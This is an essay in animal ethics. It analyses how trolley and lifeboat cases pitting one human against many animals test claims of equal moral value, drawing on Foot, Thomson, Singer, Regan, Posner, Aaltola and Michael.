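# One Human or Many Animals: Extreme Cases and the Reductio of "All Life Is Equal"

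## The cases and the views they test

Animal ethics is the study of what humans owe to other animals. Several of its best-known theories include some claim of equality: that an animal's pain matters as much as a human's, that humans and many animals have the same value as individuals, or even that every living thing has the same worth. Critics often reply with an extreme case, a choice between one human's life and the lives of some number of cows, dogs, mice or shrimp. They argue that anyone who takes the equality seriously must give an absurd answer.

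One such case comes from a popular essay, Daily Philosophy's *How Many Cows Does It Take?* A runaway trolley is heading for *n* cows, and a bystander can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. Is there any number of cows for which the bystander should throw the switch? Someone who thinks a cow's life is worth exactly as much as a human's might divert the trolley for two cows. Other people would refuse at any number, including the essay's largest, eight billion cows, or one for each person on Earth.

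Your answer to the cow trolley depends both on how much you think the cows and the human are worth and on whether you think a bystander may kill, and a single number cannot settle both questions. So if you would throw the switch for a thousand cows but not for 999, it doesn't follow that your exchange rate, the number of animal lives that you count as equal in value to one human life, is about a thousand cows.

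### Killing and not saving

The trolley problem comes from a paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer toward the one. She then described a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages. The judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, yet most of us find it appalling.

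Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way the tram goes, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and the stricter duty not to injure forbids this.

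In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by who happens to be near a switch. The change matters because a passer-by who does nothing only lets the five die, whereas if he throws the switch he kills the one. Thomson thought that he may still throw it, but that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients. The puzzle is to explain the difference, since the surgeon too would be killing one person when he could have let five die. More than twenty years later, Thomson changed her mind and decided that the passer-by may not throw the switch. The cow trolley is a passer-by case, so it raises this dispute in addition to any question about cows.

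Foot's paper also contains a rescue case, in which nobody has to kill. A patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a scarce drug, and then five others arrive, each of whom could live on a fifth of it. The doctors let the one die, with regret, and few people would blame them, because they are choosing between aiding one person and aiding five. Schmidtz (1998), in *Are All Species Equal?*, asks what we would do if we could save a drowning chimpanzee or a drowning mouse but not both. In the rescue version of the cow trolley, a human and some number of dogs are in the water, and the only boat can reach either the human or the dogs.

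Some lifeboat cases involve rescue, and others are closer to killing. Choosing which swimmer to pull out of the water is a rescue. Throwing a passenger out of an overloaded boat looks much more like killing, even though everyone aboard will drown if nobody goes overboard. The American philosopher Tom Regan's much-discussed example of a dog among human survivors is of this second kind.

The format matters because a refusal to divert the trolley doesn't show how someone values the lives at stake. Suppose that someone refuses to divert it away from a hundred cows and onto one human. She may think the human's life is worth more than the cows' lives put together, or she may think that she has no business killing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm that makes the point with humans alone. Five people are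 on the main track and five are on the side track. All ten lives are worth the same, yet it seems clear that a bystander must not turn the trolley from one group to the other.

The distortion also affects the number. Someone might regard a cow and a human as exact equals but believe that nobody may kill one individual to save fewer than five. She would throw the switch to save five cows but not to save two. If we read the five as an exchange rate, we would wrongly conclude that she ranks humans well above cows.

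Critics could improve the test by using a rescue case or by reversing the trolley case. In the reversed case, the human is on the main track and the cows are on the siding, so any reluctance to kill counts in the cows' favour. Someone who still diverts the trolley onto a hundred cows must think either that the human's life outweighs theirs or that killing a cow is much easier to justify than killing a human. Both views involve a difference between humans and cows, which is what the critics wanted to find out about.

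Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarians, the most familiar kind, measure results by the welfare of everyone affected. Consequentialists think that doing harm, including killing, is in itself no worse than allowing it, so they see the same moral question in the trolley and rescue boat cases. Nearly all their opponents disagree, and many of them appeal to moral rights. A moral right is an individual's claim on others that limits how they may treat it, even when they could do more good by ignoring the claim. Foot, borrowing from a jurisprudence textbook, distinguishes the right not to be harmed from the right to be helped. Someone who believes in a strong right not to be harmed can hold that a cow's life is worth as much as a human's and still never throw the switch, whether for two cows or for eight billion.

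A critic who calls it absurd for the bystander to kill a human for the sake of two cows has found a problem with a set of claims, including one about equality, one about when killing is permissible, and an assumption about adding lives together. The absurdity alone does not show which of these to reject.

The kind of reaction that "absurd" expresses also matters. Philosophers who use cases as evidence usually have in mind considered judgements, which are moral beliefs that survive an honest effort to think coolly, impartially and with the relevant facts in view. This definition follows Regan (2004). *The Case for Animal Rights* contrasts such beliefs with "gut responses" and tests a moral theory by whether it agrees with them, as well as by its consistency, precision, scope and parsimony. Regan adds that a principle with enough support from elsewhere can lead us to revise a considered judgement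 or give it up. A defender of animals who accepts his method therefore cannot dismiss extreme cases as mere squeamishness, though critics should not treat them as decisive either.

### Three claims of equality

The views under attack all concern moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally to some degree for its own sake. A dog has some moral status if part of the reason not to kick it is that the kick hurts the dog, and none if the only reason is that its owner will be upset. Another entry, *The Moral Status of Animals*, compares having moral status to showing up on a radar screen, where the strength of the signal is a separate question. Extreme cases are mostly about how much moral status a being has. Someone who thinks that cows have none can let the trolley run on without counting them.

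Two more terms are common in this debate. *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* (Jones, 2022) defines sentience, for animal ethics, as the capacity for conscious experiences that are attractive or aversive, such as pleasure, pain and fear. Speciesism is the practice of giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s, while campaigning in Oxford, to name a prejudice he thought similar to racism.

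Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian philosopher, made the word famous. He defends the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equally strong interests the same weight, whatever the species. If a pig is in worse pain than a human and there is only one dose of painkiller, the pig has the stronger claim to it. The principle covers all sentient beings and nothing else. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it will suffer, while a stone has no such interest. Which beings are sentient is partly a scientific question, and the answer has come to include more animals. Philosophers now argue on the basis of sentience that fish, octopuses and crabs have moral status, while the status of insects remains very uncertain. As a utilitarian, Singer accepts that other interests can always in principle outweigh an animal's, so his position is not a theory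 of animal rights, though people often call it one. He also doesn't claim that all sentient beings have equally valuable lives, since humans and mice may have quite different interests in going on living.

Regan defends animal rights with a theory about beings he calls subjects-of-a-life. They perceive, remember, want things and anticipate what is coming, and what happens to them matters to them. In his view, every such being has inherent value, which belongs to the individual itself and does not depend on how happy, talented or useful it is. Inherent value does not come in degrees, so a rabbit that is a subject-of-a-life has as much of it as the reader. From this Regan derives an equal right to respectful treatment, which forbids anyone to use such a being as a mere resource for others. He draws a deliberately cautious line at mentally normal mammals of a year or more, though he thinks there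 is abundant reason to add birds and that fish may qualify. He considers being a subject-of-a-life sufficient for inherent value, but does not say it is necessary. The equality he defends holds between individuals, and he never says that their lives are equally rich or that each of them loses as much by dying.

The American philosopher Paul Taylor goes much further than either. Taylor (2005), in *La ética del respeto a la naturaleza*, the Spanish translation of a 1981 article, starts from the idea that a thing can have a good of its own without caring about it. Trees, he supposes, have no knowledge, desires or feelings. Yet someone who drives a bulldozer too close to a tree and crushes its roots has harmed it, and someone who waters it has done it good. An organism therefore need not be sentient to have a good of its own. To say that it has inherent worth is to say that every moral agent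 should take its good into account, and that its flourishing is worth pursuing as an end, for its own sake. Taylor concludes, in words that Schmidtz quotes, that all living things have "the same inherent worth". This includes oaks, mosquitoes and presumably bacteria. Taylor wrote mainly about wild organisms in natural ecosystems. He grants that creatures bred by humans, such as dairy cows, have a good of their own in the same sense, but he does not try in the article to work out what we owe them.

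Regan's "inherent value" and Taylor's "inherent worth" sound interchangeable, and the slogan "all life is equal" conflates both with Singer's principle. Only Taylor's view comes close to the slogan. Changing the victims on the track shows how far apart the three positions are. With grown cows, Singer's and Regan's views both apply, and a reader can extend Taylor's to cover the case. With shrimp, Singer's principle applies if shrimp are sentient, while Regan's cautious line leaves them out without declaring that they have no value. With redwoods, only Taylor's view treats the trees as equal to the human on the other track. An argument that it would be monstrous to let a child die for two redwoods may therefore be a problem for Taylor, but Singer and Regan can accept its conclusion.

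The three also differ on what the bystander may do. Singer, as a utilitarian, has to weigh the interests on both sides and act on the result. Regan holds that adding up the benefits to others cannot justify intentionally harming one subject-of-a-life. Taylor's claim of equal worth does not by itself require the bystander to count lives. So the charge that equality leads to absurd trades may apply to one of these philosophers and not another, or it may depend on premises that none of them holds.

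## How the argument from extreme cases works

Spelled out, the critics' argument has four parts:

- Equal Value: the life of a human and the life of an animal (or, against Paul Taylor, of any living thing) are worth the same.
- Addition: the value of many lives is the sum of their separate values.
- Action: when we cannot save everyone, we ought to save the greater value, and we may save either side if the values are equal.
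- Verdict: we must save the human.

Suppose that a human and two mice are in the water and the only boat can reach either the human or the mice. Let the human's life be worth *v*, where *v* is more than zero. By Equal Value, each mouse's life is worth *v* as well. By Addition, the two mice together are worth 2*v*. Since 2*v* is greater than *v*, Action implies that we ought to save the mice. But by Verdict we ought to save the human, and the boat cannot reach both, so at least one of the four claims is false. (This last step assumes that nobody can have a duty to do each of two things when she can do only one. Some philosophers who believe in tragic dilemmas deny that, but few of them would count a human and two mice as a tragic dilemma.)

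The four claims can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't settle which one to give up. Any three imply that the fourth is false. If we keep Equal Value, Addition and Action, then Verdict is false and we should row to the mice. If we keep Addition, Action and Verdict, then two mice are together worth less than one human, so Equal Value is false and a mouse's life is worth less than half as much as a human's.

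Mathematicians use reductio all the time without this trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* gives the ancient proof that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. The proof assumes that they do, so that the diagonal is *n* units long and the side is *m* units long, where *n* and *m* are whole numbers with no common factor. Pythagoras' theorem then gives *n*² = 2*m*², so *n* is even, and it follows that *m* is even too. This contradicts the assumption that they have no common factor. We reject the assumption of a common measure rather than Pythagoras' theorem because everything else in the proof was already established. Addition, Action and Verdict are not established in that way, and each is rejected by some serious philosophers.

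Logic limits how confident we can be in all four claims at once. If they cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least one. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of Addition, Action and Verdict can therefore be at most 15 per cent sure of Equal Value. The same limit applies to Verdict for someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of the other three.

### What the different numbers test

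The cases that weigh one human against one dog, a handful of animals, and millions of animals depend on different premises. Critics use them as if they were stronger and weaker versions of the same argument.

The simplest case has one human and one dog, so it doesn't require adding up the value of several lives. In *Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas*, Michael (1997) imagines a lifeboat with one place left. Equal Value and Action imply that we may save either, even by tossing a coin, but Verdict implies that we may not. Michael expects "practically universal assent" to saving the human, whether people must decide instantly or have time to think, though he allows for exceptions, such as a human who is a murderous dictator. He thinks the conflict between this judgment and the claim that all lives are equally valuable is reason enough to reject the claim.

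Michael also gives a version of the case without humans. If a chimpanzee and an earthworm were drowning and we could save only one, most of us would save the chimpanzee. The critic's objection therefore need not rest on any special status for humans. Someone who thinks humans have no such status could still find it incredible that a chimpanzee and an earthworm have an equal claim to be saved.

Even the one-against-one case depends on Action. Someone might think the dog's life is worth as much as the human's but that we should save the human for another reason, perhaps because we made him a promise or because we care more about our own kind. Michael replies that promises and debts exist in only some lifeboats, while we judge that we should save the human in nearly all of them. He thinks a general preference for our own kind amounts to "benevolent speciesism". That is a fair complaint against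 anyone who also claims to reject speciesism, but it has less force against people who think some loyalty to one's species is as innocent as loyalty to one's family. For them, the lifeboat case is no evidence about what the dog's life is worth.

When the choice is between one human and a few animals, such as the two mice, Equal Value and Addition together imply that we have a duty to let the human drown. With only one animal, Equal Value implied only that we were permitted to. A duty sounds worse, which is probably why critics like to use examples with more than one animal. The argument also applies to people who rank humans only slightly above animals. If you think that a human is worth three dogs, you have to let the human drown to save four.

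But the extra mouse also gives the defender of equality another claim to deny. She can reject Addition, perhaps because no individual suffers the sum of two deaths, and then she no longer has a duty to save the mice. She still can't justify Verdict, because she considers each mouse the human's equal and so has no reason to prefer the human. The one-against-one case is as awkward for her as before. A critic who mainly wants to refute Equal Value therefore has a stronger argument with one mouse than with two.

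When the number of animals is vast, the argument hardly depends on equality. Let *k* be the number of animals worth one human. Given Addition, *n* animals are worth *n*/*k* human lives, which is more than one whenever *n* is greater than *k*. Equal Value is the special case in which *k* is 1. Someone who thinks a human is worth a million mice has to let the human drown to save a million and one. If that is absurd, it is a problem for nearly everyone who thinks that mice have some value and that value adds up.

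By the same reasoning, if we must save one human rather than *n* mice, a mouse's life is worth less than 1/*n* of a human's. If we must do so however large *n* is, a mouse's life is worth less than every such fraction, so its value must be zero, assuming it isn't negative. A critic who accepts Addition and Action, and who would save the human however many mice there were, is therefore committed to saying that mice's lives have no value. Most critics don't want to say that. They can instead reject Addition, for instance by adopting limited aggregation, the view that many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it.

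The best-known example of this kind comes from Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge. In Singer and Posner's *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner* (2001), an exchange of letters in the magazine *Slate*, Posner supposed that a normal human's life is only a hundred times more valuable than a normal chimpanzee's. He argued that Singer would then have to concede that someone who must kill either one human or 101 chimpanzees should kill the human. Posner reported "deep revulsion" at results like this.

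Posner begins by granting that the two lives are unequal, though people often cite his example as an objection to equality. He goes further in a later letter, where he writes that killing one person to save 101 chimpanzees would be wrong even if the human's life were only a hundred times as valuable as a chimpanzee's. So he must be rejecting either Addition or Action, not the exchange rate. His example would work just as well against someone who set the rate at a million and had to choose between one person and a million and one chimpanzees.

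By the time Singer replied, Posner had restated the example in terms of mental ability, arguing that if a chimpanzee has one per cent of a normal human's, Singer must sacrifice the human for 101 chimpanzees. Singer addressed only this version, answering that he had never said that mental ability "can be aggregated in this way". This is a good answer to the restated example, since a being with a hundredth of our mental ability might have a life worth far less than a hundredth of ours, or far more. Posner then suggested that chimpanzees might have one per cent of our ability to see ourselves as existing over time, which Singer thinks helps to explain why some killings are worse than others. That still doesn't give a ratio between the values of the lives. But Posner's original version mentioned only the value of lives, and a utilitarian who puts any finite number on that ratio has to accept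 sacrificing the human for a large enough number of chimpanzees.

The agent's role also changes between Posner's letters. In the first, the agent kills whichever option he chooses, like Foot's tram driver. In the later one, he kills a person to save chimpanzees, like Thomson's passer-by at the switch. The rescue version of Action does not cover the later letter. To conclude that the agent should kill, in that case or in the cow trolley, we need a stronger version, on which we may kill to save the greater value.

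Opponents of animal experiments are often asked about the reverse killing case, whether they would let thousands of people die if an experiment on a single animal could save them. Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, responds by asking whether the experimenter would use an orphaned human infant if that were the only way to save many lives. Neither case is a problem for equality, since thousands of lives outweigh one even if every life is worth the same. An opponent who still refuses the animal experiment rejects the stronger version of Action. An experimenter who refuses to use the infant rejects it too, and then has to explain why he accepts it when the victim is a monkey.

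### Contradictions and oddities

The philosopher Elisa Aaltola doubts that most of these arguments are really reductios. In *Animal Ethics and the Argument from Absurdity* (2010), she points out that a reductio in formal logic ends in a contradiction, while the arguments critics bring against animal ethics usually end in something that merely seems odd. We can hold without contradiction that animals have rights and that these rights make enormous demands on us. She calls this looser pattern the "argument from absurdity" and notes that we can escape it simply by not finding the result absurd.

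Common usage of "reductio" is broader. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds, which end in a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or an implausibility or anomaly, though it adds that logicians and mathematicians generally mean only the first. Aaltola's "argument from absurdity" corresponds to the third.

The four claims about the mice strictly contradict each other, but only because Verdict is one of them. The other three imply that we should save two mice, which is surprising but not contradictory. Writing the judgement down as a premise therefore doesn't strengthen the argument, but it does show where the argument's strength comes from. Aaltola concludes that, from a purely logical point of view, the argument need not have any moral relevance, because what people find absurd varies with their culture and opinions. This goes too far, because any argument fails to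 persuade someone who denies one of its premises, and what matters is how much support the premise has. Verdict has a good deal of support in the one-against-one case, including, as Michael observes, the agreement of most egalitarians. Aaltola also objects that critics sometimes assume the superiority of humans in order to prove it, which is a complaint about the quality of that support.

The arguments from absurdity she catalogues vary widely, and some involve conflicts between humans and animals. Critics say that believers in equality would have to toss a coin in the lifeboat case. Eric Moore argues that they would have no way to choose between a hiker and the wolf attacking him. Mary Anne Warren argues that, on this view, farmers could not harvest their fields, because harvesting kills thousands of small animals and an interest in living outweighs an interest in harvesting. She cites Posner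 twice, once on favouring 100 chimpanzees over one human and once on a case about an infant and a dog.

Other arguments in the catalogue have no human victim. Carl Cohen objects that if all sentient animals were equal, oysters and whales would have the same moral value and we could not settle a conflict between them. Worming a dog might become a serious moral matter, and we might have to restrict the movements of elk and bears in case they stepped on mice and frogs. J. Baird Callicott and Mark Sagoff argue that if rabbits have rights, we have to protect them from foxes as well as from people. Roger Scruton adds that a law enforcing such rights would soon drive predators to extinction.

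Some cases on this list are meant to show that equality gives no answer, as with the hiker and the wolf, and others that it gives the wrong answer, as with the chimpanzees. Both complaints can't be true of the same case. Equality leaves the choice open when the numbers are the same, but once there is a second wolf, Equal Value, Addition and Action together give a definite answer. Aaltola replies to the first complaint that choosing between humans can be painfully hard too, and nobody infers from this that humans are unequal or that we should abolish human rights. She adds that when we favour one human over another in an emergency, we do not imply that his life is worth more. Both points are sound, but neither answers the complaint that equality gives the wrong answer.

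Several of the examples do not concern the value of lives. In Posner's letters to Singer, a dog threatens to bite an infant, and the only way to prevent the bite is to cause the dog more pain than the bite would cause the infant. Posner thinks it would be monstrous to spare the dog. Nobody in this case will die, so it is at most an objection to equal consideration of interests, and whether Equal Value is true makes no difference to that objection.

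In the harvest case, the farmer kills the animals. This is awkward for those who answer the trolley case by refusing to kill, because the same objection to killing favours the mice in the wheat. Aaltola replies that we need not give up what is necessary for our basic welfare, even if animals die as an unintended result. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it makes an exception to the duty not to kill, and a defender of animal rights would have to say how wide the exception is.

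Predation resembles the trolley case, with a fox in place of the human. A fox kills hundreds of rabbits in her lifetime, so if a fox and a rabbit have equally valuable lives and values add up, the rabbits' lives are worth more in total. To save them, however, we would have to kill the fox or let her starve, and Aaltola thinks our duty not to interfere with her is stronger than our duty to help the rabbits. She also cites Evelyn Pluhar's argument that ending predation would wreck ecosystems and cause more death and suffering than it prevented. Moore objects that we could save the occasional rabbit without any such effect. Aaltola replies that saving one rabbit isn't absurd, since plenty of people who care little for animal ethics would do it if the chase ran through their picnic. A critic who calls the conclusion absurd therefore has to specify whether he means an occasional rescue, which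 is quite ordinary, or ending predation everywhere, which would be harmful.

### Running the argument backwards

Aaltola notes that arguments from absurdity are often jokes, such as the claim that if cows have inherent value, then surely carrots do too. The most famous joke of this kind dates from 1792, when Thomas Taylor, an English translator of Plato (not to be confused with the later Paul Taylor), anonymously published a satire on Mary Wollstonecraft's defences of the rights of men and of women and on Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man*. In his *Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, Taylor pretends to prove that animals are fully equal to humans. He argues that brutes possess reason and that we should therefore stop eating them, and he presents magpies as natural musicians, oxen as arithmeticians and dogs as actors. He closes by inviting an abler writer to make the same case for vegetables,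 minerals and clods of earth.

Animal Ethics' *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* (2008) reduces the satire to three claims that cannot all be true:

- If women have rights, then animals have rights.
- Animals do not have rights.
- Women have rights.

Taylor and the 2008 post both accept that if women have rights, so do animals. Taylor thought it obvious that animals have no rights, so he concluded that women have none either. The 2008 post
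 starts from the obviousness of women's rights and concludes that animals have rights too. Logicians call the post's inference, from "if P then Q" and P to Q, modus ponens. They call Taylor's, from "if P then Q" and the falsity of Q to the falsity of P, modus tollens. Hence the philosophers' saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* describes this as a generalisation of reductio, since anyone who can't believe the conclusion of a valid argument can treat it as an argument against its premises.

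We could also deny the conditional. Wollstonecraft would probably have done this, because she held in the *Rights of Woman* that reason makes humans superior to brutes, as *The Place of Animals in Wollstonecraft's Early Educational Writings* (Yücel, 2024) explains. If rights depend on reason, and women have it while dogs do not, the parody fails at the first step. Singer thinks this kind of reply is correct up to a point, since dogs can't vote and so it makes no sense to give them a right to vote. But he prefers to answer Thomas Taylor directly, and finds nothing absurd in extending the basic principle of equality to brutes, provided that we understand it as equal consideration, not identical treatment.

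Henry Salt, an English campaigner, took the joke seriously a century after its publication. His *Animals' Rights* (1892) cites it to show that "the mockery of one generation may become the reality of the next". When Lord Erskine spoke up for animals in the House of Lords in 1811, his fellow peers jeered. Eleven years later Parliament passed Martin's Act, which protected cattle and beasts of burden from ill-treatment. Animal Ethics remarks that vegetables eventually gained a defender too, when Paul Taylor published his theory of respect for all living things.

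This history is a good reason to distrust ridicule, but it is weaker evidence against Verdict than it looks. Thomas Taylor's readers thought it ridiculous that animals should have any rights, and a law against beating cattle is enough to show they were too confident. Letting a human drown to save two mice goes much further than that law. Salt himself held that animals possess individuality "to a far less extent than men", so he could consistently have endorsed Verdict.

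Philosophers have a verb, "outsmart", for accepting the conclusion that was supposed to refute you. The Non Sequitur, a blog about arguments, quotes the word's entry in a humorous philosophical dictionary. It is named after the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who conceded that his theory would sometimes make it right to hang an innocent man, as Foot's judge is under pressure to do. Someone who outsmarts the critics of Equal Value says that we should save the two mice rather than the human. Her position is consistent, so the critic can only ask whether her reasons for Equal Value are stronger than her reasons, and everyone else's, for saving the human.

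Singer and Posner disagreed about this kind of comparison. If philosophy teaches that being human is morally irrelevant, Posner wrote, then "it is philosophy that will have to go". Singer replied that the instinctive reactions have to go instead, and recalled that people once defended laws against homosexuality by appealing to the sound moral instincts of ordinary citizens. Yet in the case of the 101 chimpanzees, Singer did not agree that the human should be killed. He denied that his principle of equality implied this, and in his opening letter he had already allowed that we may give greater weight to saving the lives of beings with the mental abilities of normal humans.

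## Equal consideration and equal value of lives

Singer could take this position without contradicting himself, because equal consideration of interests and Equal Value are different claims. Giving a dog equal consideration means weighing its interests on the same scale as a human's. We can do that and still find that the human has far more at stake, just as a fair judge can award one claimant a hundred times as much in damages as another.

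In a 2006 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Singer imagines a society of plebeians and patricians. The plebeians can have only a few preferences, which are easy to satisfy. The patricians have many more, care about them passionately and are harder to please. If nobody can change these differences, equal consideration favours spending more of a limited budget on the patricians, because that satisfies preferences most overall. Singer doubts we could measure any such difference among humans. But he thinks normal humans and other animals differ in this way in their preferences about the future, because normal humans past infancy know they exist over time and can care about next week or next summer.

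He sees no comparable gap in the capacity for pain. Mammals and birds, and perhaps all vertebrates, seem to feel pain about as much as we do, so equal consideration still rules out many practices, including keeping hens in cages. Michael quotes Singer's example of a slap. Some blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, must hurt a horse as much as a slap hurts a baby, and if it is wrong to hurt the baby that much for no good reason, it is equally wrong to hurt the horse that much. Sometimes an animal even suffers more because it understands less. We can tell prisoners of war that we will release them when the fighting ends, but a captured wild animal can't distinguish an attempt to hold it from an attempt to kill it.

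### Why death usually costs a human more

Singer holds that death affects many interests besides the interest in not dying, and that a human usually has more of them than a dog does. Michael presents this as Singer's reply to the argument that the human and the dog in the lifeboat have equal interests at stake. According to that argument, each has an interest in not dying, and death does not come in degrees.

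Several of his reasons concern suffering around the death. The human knows what is coming and so will probably suffer more before he dies. His family and friends will probably grieve more than the dog's companions. People who hear of the killing may fear for their own lives, whereas other dogs wouldn't if the dog were killed. These reasons matter, but they depend on the circumstances. If the human is a hermit asleep in the bottom of the boat, most of them no longer apply, yet hardly anyone thinks that we may then save the dog instead.

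Singer's other reasons concern what the victim loses. A normal human has greater potential for future happiness, and has plans that death would cut short, such as traveling, writing a book or learning to cook. These reasons apply to the sleeping hermit too. Singer accepts that lives therefore differ in value, and wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that rejecting speciesism doesn't commit us to counting every life as equally valuable. A critic who attributes Equal Value to him is therefore attacking a claim he rejected.

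Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, argues that death thwarts a self-aware being's desires for the future, such as finishing its studies, having children or simply going on living. A merely conscious being has desires only for the moment. It falls asleep without expecting to wake up, so if we killed it painlessly in its sleep and a similar animal took its place, there would be no difference from its own point of view. Singer concludes that such beings are replaceable, meaning that the birth of one can make up for the death of another. He finds it hard to say which animals are merely conscious, but thinks it reasonable to suppose that some are.

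If mice are replaceable, this matters greatly in the case of the human and the two mice. Suppose two more mice will be born only if these two drown, perhaps because the local food supply supports a fixed number. Then the deaths of the two mice may cause almost no overall loss, while no new birth makes up for the human's death.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this asymmetry makes no sense for a utilitarian. If the aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, new preferences should be able to replace old ones, including the desire to live. Singer replies that creating a desire in order to satisfy it isn't good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He suggests treating each new preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels. But he sees a serious objection to this model. Everyone has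 some unsatisfied desires, so even a very happy life would end slightly in debt, which implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer's reply to the lifeboat case doesn't require the ledger. It depends only on the more modest claim that the human usually loses more by dying than the dog does.

We can't check that claim by asking a dog, so Singer suggests imagining a neutral position from which we choose what kind of being to live as. He thinks we would generally prefer the life with more self-awareness and rationality. Perhaps we would, but we would be choosing with human tastes, and someone who had really been both a human and a dog might not give the same answer.

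### What the lifeboat refutes

Michael argues that the case of a lifeboat with one place left refutes Equal Value but not equal consideration. The argument doesn't depend on Singer's account of why human lives are better. It would also work if, for instance, developing one's capacities made a life better whether or not one wanted to develop them.

In the consequentialist version of the argument, we ought to do whatever produces the most value, and we ought to save the human rather than the dog. Saving the human must therefore produce more value. If we set aside effects on everyone else, the two outcomes differ only in which life continues, so the human's future must contain more value than the dog's.

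A defender of Equal Value could blame consequentialism for this result, so Michael repeats the argument for people who believe in duties. We have a duty not to let the human come to harm and the same duty to the dog, and we can't fulfil both. When two duties of the same kind conflict, we should prevent the greater harm. The harm of death depends on the value of what the victim loses. So if we must save the human, he must stand to lose something of greater value than the dog does. Regan, who is not a consequentialist, also appeals to unequal harms in his lifeboat case.

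Neither version conflicts with equal consideration. We could weigh the dog's loss without discounting it because of species and still find it smaller. Michael accepts that this is a weaker equality than many environmentalists want, but he cites the horse and the stick as evidence that it still has practical consequences.

The duty-based version relies on the claim that only the size of the loss can justify saving the human. Michael admits he has "no knock-down argument" for this. He also grants that other considerations sometimes matter. For example, if an attacker tries to kill you, you may kill him in self-defence even though his life is worth as much as yours, because you are the innocent party. But he thinks nothing like this could explain saving the human in the lifeboat case. The explanation would have to be a factor that almost all versions of the story share. He thinks such a factor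 would be obvious if it existed, and he can't find one.

However, one obvious candidate for the common factor is that one of the two is a human being in every version. Michael knows this and rejects species preference on other grounds, but then his argument depends on those grounds, and the search for a common factor adds little. A preference for our own kind can't explain his example of the chimpanzee and the earthworm, but he is less sure of his judgement there, and says that some people may see nothing wrong in saving the earthworm.

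### Seventeen dogs

If the size of the loss decides who should be saved, we should be able to estimate it roughly. Suppose, using invented figures to illustrate the reasoning, that the human has 40 years left at quality 1 and the dog has 8 years left at quality 0.3. Multiplying years by quality gives a loss of 40 for the human and 2.4 for the dog. The human loses more than sixteen times as much, so he should get the only place in the lifeboat, even when we give the dog's interests full weight.

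Sixteen dogs would lose 38.4 between them, which is less than the human's 40, but seventeen would lose 40.8. So if values add, we should let the human drown to save seventeen dogs. The reply that resolves the one-against-one case only raises the number of animals needed to outweigh the human. Different figures would change that number, but enough dogs would still outweigh the human. At quality 0.1 it takes 51 dogs, and at quality 1, where a year of a dog's life is as good as a year of ours, it takes six.

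The same arithmetic can test Michael's claim about the size of the loss. If the human is a woman of 90 with two years to live, at quality 1 she loses 2 by drowning, while the dog still loses 2.4, so by this measure we should save the dog. I suspect most people would save the woman.

Someone who explains that by the size of the loss has to say that a year of a dog's life is worth less than a quarter of a year of a human's. If the woman has only a month left, the dog's year has to be worth less than about a hundredth of a human year, and it then takes more than 480 dogs to outweigh the human with 40 years left.

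A case in McMahan's (2008) *Challenges to Human Equality* gives further reason to doubt that the size of the loss explains everything. A runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless we divert it onto one of two branch lines, with a 20-year-old stuck on one and a 90-year-old on the other. The younger person would lose far more by dying, and some people think this is a good reason to divert the train toward the older one. But many liberals think equality requires us to give both an equal chance, ideally by tossing a coin. Anyone who would toss a coin here but save the 90-year-old over a young dog without hesitating can't be deciding both cases by the size of the loss. Either humans have a standing that makes it inappropriate to compare losses between them, or one of the two judgements is mistaken.

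### Humans who lack the capacities

Singer's reply raises a problem because not all humans have the capacities it relies on. Some can't make plans or think of themselves as existing over time. If those capacities make a human life more valuable than a dog's, the lives of these humans don't have that extra value.

Philosophers normally use the argument from marginal cases to defend animals. Whatever capacity supposedly sets humans above animals, such as reason or language, some humans lack it or have no more of it than some animals do. So we must either give those humans the lower standing we give animals, raise the standing of animals, or accept that moral standing doesn't depend on that capacity. Singer anticipates the reply that an infant will develop the capacity in time. He answers that anyone who relies on potential should also oppose abortion, and that potential doesn't distinguish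 an animal from a human with severe and irreversible brain damage.

But the argument also applies to Singer. In a passage that Michael quotes, Singer accepts that the balance of interests might favour the animal if the human in the lifeboat had a severe mental impairment and nobody to grieve for him. In the Cato Unbound essay, he acknowledges that the implications of his view for killing such humans are "very much at odds" with common moral convictions. A critic can therefore set aside the case of the normal human and the dog, which Singer handles well, and put a severely impaired human in the boat instead.

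Even then, the invented figures don't automatically favour the dog. If the impaired human has 40 years left at the dog's quality of 0.3, he loses 12 quality-adjusted years, as much as five dogs lose. He loses no more than the dog only if he has 8 years or fewer left, or if the dog is replaced by an animal that lives as long as we do. The 0.3 may also be wrong, because someone who can't plan may be as happy as anyone else. His quality of life is that low only if quality includes more than happiness. This doesn't make Singer's view acceptable to people who find the comparison itself offensive, but it does mean that lower capacities don't always make the loss smaller.

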